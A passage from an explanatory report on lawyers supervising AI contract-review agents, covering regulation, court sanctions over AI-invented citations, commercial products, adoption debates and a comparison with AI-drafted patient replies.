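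Standard wording for such agreements may become available. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft when it was circulated in May.

Under English and American law, a person who signs a contract is generally bound by it even if they haven't read it, unless there was fraud or something similar. Approval therefore protects a company only if the approver finds a bad term before the contract is signed. If the approver clicks through 40 redlines without reading them and the signatory signs, the company can't later escape the contract by proving that neither of them read it.

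### Where regulators require a person

The most direct regulatory test of AI legal work so far came in May 2025, when the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it had allowed to provide regulated legal services. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The system checks an invoice, drafts letters to the debtor and can prepare a claim up to trial. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before action, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

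Garfield takes a step only after the client has approved it. The SRA also sought assurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, because models too often invent it. The firm must have insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.

A plumber can confirm that a customer owes £800 for a boiler repair, but probably can't tell whether the claim is too old to bring. The SRA therefore left the solicitors responsible for legal errors even when the client had clicked "approve". Garfield's founder, a litigator, planned to check all the documents himself at first and move to sampling the riskier ones once he was confident in the results.

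This works partly because small debt claims follow fixed court rules and involve at most £10,000. The founder expects people to want human lawyers for larger claims. Conclusive Legal, another AI-based firm with SRA approval, may be a closer comparison with contract work because it offers fixed-fee document reviews as well as litigation. It launched in November 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

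#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of what a human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for problems, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the systems. The article lists automation bias as a danger overseers need to stay aware of. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

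These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the act's high-risk list. Most contract review is not on that list. The legal entry covers AI that helps courts, and others who settle disputes in a similar way, research and apply the law, so it does not apply to a company negotiating a software purchase. Other entries cover areas such as policing, credit checks on individuals and access to education, where a wrong decision could harm a person's safety or rights.

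The list does include systems that make decisions affecting the terms of people's employment, so agents that decide what to offer individual workers could be covered. For ordinary commercial contracts, a legal department can still use Article 14 as a checklist when choosing software.

### When lawyers sign without checking

The clearest failures of sign-off are court documents that cite cases an AI model invented. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database lists well over 1,000 court decisions worldwide about AI-invented material, many involving people who had no lawyer. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette, although some concerned confidentiality or supervision.

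Courts have punished approvers as well as the people who used the AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers from one firm in July 2025. One had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, and the other two put their names to the motions. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. In the English case *Ayinde*, the court referred both a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators.

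Using AI to explain an error in an AI draft can introduce another error. Chambers reports that the large law firm Pinsent Masons drew criticism for submitting invented references, then used AI to write a letter of explanation that was also wrong. The firm has since referred itself to the SRA.

All these errors came to light because somebody outside the firm had a reason to look. The opposing lawyer wants to find a bad citation, anyone with a legal database can confirm in minutes that a case doesn't exist, and a judge can impose a penalty. No judge reads a contract before it takes effect, and the only other careful reader is usually the counterparty's lawyer, whose client may gain from a mistake.

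That lawyer does have to speak up about a provision that both sides agreed on but the final contract accidentally leaves out. In a 1986 informal opinion, the ABA's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer who notices such an omission should tell the other side. This would help a buyer whose agents dropped an agreed exemption during the final edit, but not one whose agents never asked for it.

Many contract errors never cause a loss, so nobody discovers them. If a data breach exposes a missing exemption in the fourth year of a contract, the lawyer who approved it may have left and the company may have deleted the agents' memos. The small number of known failures in AI-drafted contracts is therefore weak evidence that the contracts are sound.

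The delay also affects which records a company should keep. English firms may have to show that they controlled the systems they used, according to Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026). For a contract, a useful record would include each draft, the agents' memos and the approver's changes. The company should keep it for the life of the contract and for as long afterwards as either side could sue.

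### Whether the approver only absorbs the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on operators who had struggled to understand information from an automated system.

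A contract approver can easily end up in the same position. The vendor designs the screen and usually limits its liability in its terms of sale. Managers decide how many contracts each lawyer handles. The lawyer approves the clauses that the agents flagged, and is the person on record if another clause causes a loss. Even in the Los Angeles trial, students with an AI assistant missed 16% of the defects. If a company knows this and still relies on one hurried lawyer, the lawyer's approval mostly gives the company someone to blame.

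There is still a good case for holding the lawyer responsible. Clients need someone who can explain a decision and compensate them for a bad one. An agent "has no license to lose", as Meyers and Adler put it, so a penalty would have no effect on it. A lawyer who expects to answer for the contract has a reason to read it and to refuse unsafe software. The lawyer is also in a stronger position than Elish's operators, who had to act in an emergency. A redline isn't sent until the lawyer approves it, and holding it until morning usually does little harm.

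Managers and firms also bear some of the responsibility under the rules. Rule 5.1 makes managers responsible for having proper procedures, and the SRA requires firms to have effective systems for supervision. However, under California's guidance, junior lawyers should use their own judgement about whether a supervisor's instructions to use AI are proper, so being told to approve a contract may not be a defence.

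Whether it is fair to blame the lawyer therefore depends on the lawyer's working conditions. An approver needs enough time to read everything the approval covers. For a 40-page contract, that means about an hour, plus time to think about the unusual terms. The approver also needs a daily limit on reviews. If the company wants an approval in ten minutes, it should ask the lawyer to approve only the listed edits and assign the rest of the contract to someone else.

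The approver also needs the whole contract, the playbook, the quotes behind each edit and a list of what the agents did not search. They should know what the other side has already conceded and how often the agents get each type of clause wrong.

**Power** is the condition a company can most easily grant on paper and withhold in practice. The approver must be able to rewrite an edit, delay the document, ask for a second lawyer and stop using the agents, without losing pay or standing. The SRA warns in-house solicitors that an employer's wish to expand its use of AI may conflict with their professional duties. A lawyer faces such a conflict daily if their bonus depends on how many contracts they approve.

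The table applies these conditions to some possible errors in the software contract. The last column is a judgement about fairness within the company, not a statement of law.

| Error | Could the approver have caught it? | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| A redline asks for $20,000 instead of $200,000 | Yes, by comparing it with the playbook | The approver |
| A definition on page 40 defeats the exemption, and the approver had ten minutes | Only by reading the whole contract | The manager who set the time |
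| The software marks a quote as verified, but the quote is not in the contract | Only by repeating the software's check | The vendor and whoever tested the software |
| The agents give up a term that the supplier had already conceded by email | Not without the emails | Whoever left the emails out |
| The business owner accepts a low limit after a clear warning | Yes, and the approver did | The business owner |

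A regulator or a court may still hold the lawyer responsible in the middle three cases, because the lawyer could have refused to approve the contract. A lawyer who lacks the time or information for a proper check should say so in writing before approving anything, and state which parts of the contract were not checked. The lawyer still has a duty to the client after writing this note, but it lets the client or manager decide whether to pay for a full review while the terms can still change.

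## Why sensitive fields might use supervised teams first

Law, medicine and finance are sensitive fields because a mistake can seriously harm someone's health, money or legal rights. People who expect these fields to use supervised AI teams "first" may mean that they will adopt agents before other fields do, or that they will start with supervised teams when they do adopt agents. Lawyers' duties give a legal department good reason to have a person approve what its agents write, but not necessarily a reason to buy agents early.

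One claim is that sensitive fields will adopt supervised AI teams before unsupervised ones. The other is that sensitive fields will adopt AI teams before other fields do. Either can be true without the other. For example, hospitals could start using agents ten years after software companies and still have a doctor approve everything.

### Why supervision would come first

Contract work already has most of what a supervised team needs. Professional rules hold a lawyer responsible for the work, and the existing chain of approval lets agents take over the lowest step without changing the senior roles. The work is also done in writing, so the approver can compare an edit with the playbook before it takes effect. An agent that negotiated by phone would be much harder to supervise, because it could concede a point before the lawyer had heard it.

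Until both sides sign, a company can usually take back what it has proposed, although withdrawing a concession may damage goodwill. Each approval also adds to the record of corrections that a company needs before it can safely relax its reviews. A company that starts with unsupervised agents may learn about their errors only from disputes.

Buyers also have reason to want supervision, because they often can't judge the quality of legal advice, even after paying for it. Economists call this kind of service a credence good. In a podcast for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discussed this as one reason legal services are expensive. A buyer who can't judge the edits marked on a contract relies on the lawyer who takes responsibility for them.

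Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that close supervision can last. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that requiring a person to approve every action usually destroys much of the benefit of automation. The person then starts approving actions without checking them, or a less safe competitor wins the business. They prefer audits, and monitoring that brings in a person when something looks wrong.

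That is a serious problem for a lawyer who has to click through 40 edits, but less of a problem for one who decides a few hard clauses and then reads the final document. A less safe competitor would also have trouble selling unsupervised legal work, since a licensed lawyer would still have to be responsible for it.

Supervision does not always come first in sensitive fields. In finance, trading software acts in fractions of a second, so nobody can approve each trade. Many people think automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within the hour. Regulators later introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Approval is much easier to keep for contracts, which can nearly always wait for a lawyer.

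Supervision also seems to come first in fields that are not especially sensitive, such as software. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Agents now do much of the building, but people still make most of the decisions and remain accountable for the result, even though software has very few regulatory barriers.

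Sensitive fields may differ from software development in how long close supervision lasts. Experienced users of Claude Code often let it work without approving individual actions. A signed contract is harder to reverse than most software changes, so legal departments have reason to keep requiring approval for longer.

### Supervised contract tools already in use

Four recent products and services fit the claim about supervision. They are weaker evidence about teams, because public descriptions don't always make clear whether one agent or several does the work.

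| Product or service | What the AI does | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Legal | Checks a contract against a playbook and proposes tracked edits | The edits, one by one or all together |
| Project Apollo | Compares a draft with a law firm's precedents and playbooks, then suggests amendments | The output, which a senior lawyer signs off |
| Mixus | Produces redlines and lists of issues in reply to an email | Whatever the firm's rules require, such as a partner's sign-off before the client sees the work |
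| Crosby | Suggests changes and examines the other side's | At least the trickier changes, which go to Crosby's lawyers |

#### Copilot for Legal

Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October 2026. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes Microsoft as the fourth large AI company in five months to release a legal product, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The AI works out how a clause should change, and Word inserts the change as an ordinary tracked edit. Lawyers can also give it longer jobs, such as tracking deadlines across many contracts.

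The product grew out of Legal Agent, a tool Microsoft released to early users in April. Chauhan (2026) explains in *Word*, Microsoft's announcement of that tool, that users see citations for each suggestion and review all edits before approving them. They can apply suggestions one at a time or across the whole document. Applying them all at once saves time on punctuation, but it lets a hurried lawyer accept a new liability limit without reading it. Microsoft makes users solely responsible for checking the output.

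In Legal Agent's first six months, more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten. That is only about 55 edits per user, so many users were probably just trying it out. The discarded edits suggest that users weren't approving everything automatically, but the figures don't show whether they discarded the right ones. Microsoft also reported good scores from its own tests, but no results from an independent legal benchmark.

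#### Project Apollo

Shoosmiths, a British law firm, spent a year building and testing its own contract review tool with Microsoft's support, and began deploying it across the firm in June 2026. LawFuel's *Shoosmiths Launches Microsoft-linked AI Contract Review Platform* (2026) reports that the tool flags where a draft departs from the firm's standards, suggests amendments and explains its reasoning. Shoosmiths hopes the tool will save several hours per document, but that saving has not yet been measured.

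The firm also expects the explanations to help junior lawyers learn faster. That could partly address the worry that juniors will lose the practice they need, but only if they form their own view of a clause before reading the tool's explanation.

#### Mixus

Mixus sells AI agents that lawyers use by email. A lawyer sends the agent a document and a request, copying in colleagues, and the agent replies with the finished work. Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) records a talk by Mixus co-founder Elliot Katz. Katz is a former lawyer whose previous company let people remotely steer driverless vehicles that got into trouble. He says several of the 20 largest US law firms use Mixus.

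Mixus's software can hold a document until someone signs off. Some firms require at least one partner to approve AI work before it goes to a client, and the email trail shows who approved it.

Someone in the audience asked how Mixus prevents rubber-stamping. Katz answered that the reviewer's name is on record, which creates the same pressure that a junior lawyer feels today. But a name on record shows only that someone approved the document. In Katz's demonstration, an associate wrote, "I looked at everything, and everything looks good," which a lawyer could have written without reading a single clause. The questioner thought that reviewers should have to show they understand what they are approving, which would be a stronger check.

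#### Crosby

Crosby, which helped build the RedlineBench test described earlier, is a law firm that sells contract review by agents and lawyers working together. Customers send it a contract by email or Slack. According to Lux Capital's *We're Backing Crosby to End the Billiable Hour for Laywers*, the AI suggests changes or examines the other side's, and sends the trickier ones to Crosby's lawyers with an explanation. In late 2025, Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster* put the median time to return a redline at 58 minutes and the volume at 1,000 contracts every three weeks.

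Wharton Magazine describes Crosby's agents as supervised by human attorneys, but Lux Capital's account leaves open whether a lawyer also reads the changes that the AI classes as routine. If no lawyer does, nobody at Crosby would catch a dangerous change that the AI had misclassified. Lux Capital is an investor in Crosby, so its account is likely to be favourable.

Crosby charges a fee for each contract it reviews. In *Crosby is Redefining Legal Work with AI-Powered Contract Automation*, Bain Capital Ventures, another investor in the company, presents this as an improvement on hourly billing, which rewards slow work. But a fee per contract gives Crosby an incentive to check quickly, so its customers have reason to ask how it measures the errors its lawyers miss.

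All four companies have a commercial reason to emphasise human oversight, and some other products already accept compliant contracts automatically. The examples still support the claim about supervision, because Crosby, which has built its whole business around AI, employs lawyers to check the work.

### Whether sensitive fields would adopt AI teams before others

One reason to adopt supervised teams early in sensitive fields is that experts such as lawyers and doctors are expensive, so each hour saved is worth more. Many of these fields also have more work than their experts can handle. *AI agents still need a human in the mix for legal tasks* (Huber, 2025) quotes an analyst who says that companies' own legal teams are overwhelmed. Some of Crosby's customers had waited days for a law firm's redlines while a sale was on hold. According to Bain Capital Ventures, smaller companies often pay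 for an expensive firm, make do with ChatGPT or skip the review altogether. For a company that would otherwise skip the review, even an imperfect supervised one may be an improvement.

Supervision can also win over buyers who would refuse an unsupervised product. But software companies never faced that obstacle, so removing it could help sensitive fields catch up but doesn't explain why they would use supervised teams first.

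Expensive mistakes are a reason to delay adoption. In the earlier example, agents cut a contract review from 180 minutes to 125, which saves $275 at $50 per ten minutes. If using them raises the chance of missing a $100,000 mistake by more than 0.275 percentage points, the company loses money on average. Suppose a programmer saves the same amount on a change that would cost $2,000 to fix if it went wrong. The chance of a mistake could rise by almost 14 percentage points before it cancelled out the saving. These figures are invented, but they show why a field with expensive experts can still have good reason to wait.

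#### The argument that safety slows adoption

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime. Most of these systems relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The two think a major reason is that complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise.

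They give the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, which sells hospital record systems. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In many cases that meant the doctor already suspected sepsis, so the tool had learned partly from the decision it was supposed to anticipate.

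Doctors decided what to do about each alert, but a missed case produced no alert. A person approving a contract has the same problem when the draft omits a clause. Giving a person the final decision may therefore not be enough to make a sensitive field adopt a tool quickly.

Slow feedback delays learning too. AlphaZero, an AI system, played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not safely let an unreliable car practise on public roads at the same scale. Contract agents have a similar difficulty, because errors in contracts usually surface much later than errors in code.

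Confidentiality also slows purchases. Katz says that law firms put Mixus through very long security reviews, and that some major firms still keep all their data on their own computers instead of in the cloud. Liability deters buyers too. Harvey tells customers that a lawyer should review any final output, and Microsoft's terms are similar, so the buyer carries most of the risk of a mistake.

#### The reply that bold users set the pace

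The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, disagrees. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, even though the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan immediately. The reply cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

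The survey of doctors is weaker evidence than it seems because it covered only doctors who already used language models, as a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project article pointed out.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and regulation to keep most doctors from handing their decisions over to AI.

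The two sides partly measure different things. Individual lawyers and doctors have been quick to ask AI for help, while institutions have been slower to let it do whole pieces of work. A supervised team is closer to the institutional use, because a company has to connect the team to its documents, write the playbook and decide who approves what. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay criticising Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts their point that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields.

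The reply does raise a problem for the claim about supervision. When an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot without telling the legal department, nobody has to approve the output and there is no record of a review. If a company takes two years to approve a supervised system, its staff may spend those two years using AI without supervision.

### What the adoption figures show

Published figures can make law look like either a leader or a laggard, depending on what they count.

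| Field | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Less than 1% of the world's 5,000 biggest companies (September 2025) | Use of agents for legal work |
| Law | 87%, about double the previous figure (March 2026) | Adoption of legal AI in general |
| Medicine | 85% of Epic's customers (March 2026) | Any use of AI |
| Software | Eight times as many lines of code, but 30% more releases (reported in June 2026) | Effect of agents on about 100,000 developers |
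| Finance | No comparable figure | – |

Huber quotes the estimate of less than 1% from an analyst at the research company Gartner. The figures for March 2026 come from *The Intake*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai. *The Intake* argues that law and medicine are adopting AI fastest because compliance work is ideal for it. A blog post is weak support for such a broad conclusion, and the 87% could include lawyers who use AI just to summarise an email.

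Medicine has become more open to AI. City Journal reports that the number of AI applications approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose from roughly 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years. Most of them help doctors read scans, which is very different from having a team of agents propose decisions. In an essay reposted by HEAL Security, a doctor reports losing count of the generative AI products offered at work, none of which the FDA had approved for medical use. Epic also launched a platform for building healthcare agents in March, so hospitals now have a way to adopt them, but it isn't clear how many will.

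Software appears to be well ahead in using agents. Narayanan and Kapoor call its adoption of AI exceptionally rapid, and developers were using coding agents on a large scale while Microsoft was still testing its legal agent with 1,800 people. This is evidence against the claim that sensitive fields might come first, although the figures measure different things and the estimate for legal agents is more than a year old.

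The gains that companies have reported in law have also been modest. Salesforce, a software company, uses agents to answer its sales staff's questions about customer agreements, negotiate contracts and sort requests for its legal team. Its lawyers always check the agents' work. A pilot made negotiating confidentiality agreements 25% quicker, and in 2025 the company expected to save about 9,500 hours a year on compliance and risk tasks. If its legal team of about 500 people saved all of that time, each would save about 19 hours a year, or roughly half a working week.

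To get larger savings, people might have to check the agents' work less. The analyst who described legal teams as overwhelmed told Huber that doing more work faster would depend partly on leaving the AI "to its own devices". A legal department may therefore adopt agents because they are supervised and then come under pressure to supervise them less.

### Contracts compared with replies to patients

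AI-drafted replies to patients are a useful comparison because they use the same basic arrangement. A patient sends a question, the AI drafts an answer, and a doctor edits it and decides whether to send it.

Gizmodo's *Doctors Say AI Is Introducing Slop Into Patient Care* describes Christopher Sharp, a clinical professor at Stanford, trying this with a tool based on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. A patient wrote that their lips itched after eating a tomato. The AI's draft expressed sympathy and suggested the problem was probably mild.

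Some features of contract work carry over to this case better than others.

| Feature | Contract redline | Reply to a patient | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed person answers for it | A lawyer | A doctor | Yes |
| The approver can read and change it before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A written standard to check it against | The playbook | Medical guidelines, but the answer also depends on the patient | Partly |
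| A chance to correct it after release | Often, until both sides sign | Only if the patient has not yet acted on it | Much less |
| Who receives it | Usually another lawyer | A patient who may not recognise bad advice | No |
| Time the job takes without AI | Often hours | Often minutes | No |

It is hard to save time by supervising AI drafts when the task is this short. Suppose a doctor can write a reply in three minutes and 80% of the AI's drafts are usable. By the earlier formula, the drafts save time only if the doctor checks each one in less than 2.4 minutes. Opening the patient's record to check allergies and current medicines could easily take that long. A doctor who wants to save time is therefore tempted to judge the draft by whether it sounds sensible, which fluent drafts usually do.

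Omissions are as hard to notice in medical replies as in contracts. Itchy lips after eating can be the start of a severe allergic reaction, so a safe reply should ask whether the patient has any swelling or trouble breathing. If the draft leaves that question out, the doctor has no wrong sentence to correct. A clinic could write a short checklist for common symptoms, much as a playbook lists the clauses a contract must contain.

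Feedback can come faster in a clinic than in contract work, because a patient who gets worse may write back the same day. This feedback helps the clinic learn which drafts are unsafe, but it may come too late to help that patient.

A clinic could also treat messages differently according to risk, as a legal department does with clauses. A request to move an appointment is low-risk, like a formatting edit, so reviewing the reply would probably not be worth a doctor's time. But sorting messages reliably is difficult, because a patient who asks for a later appointment may mention in the last line that their chest has been hurting.
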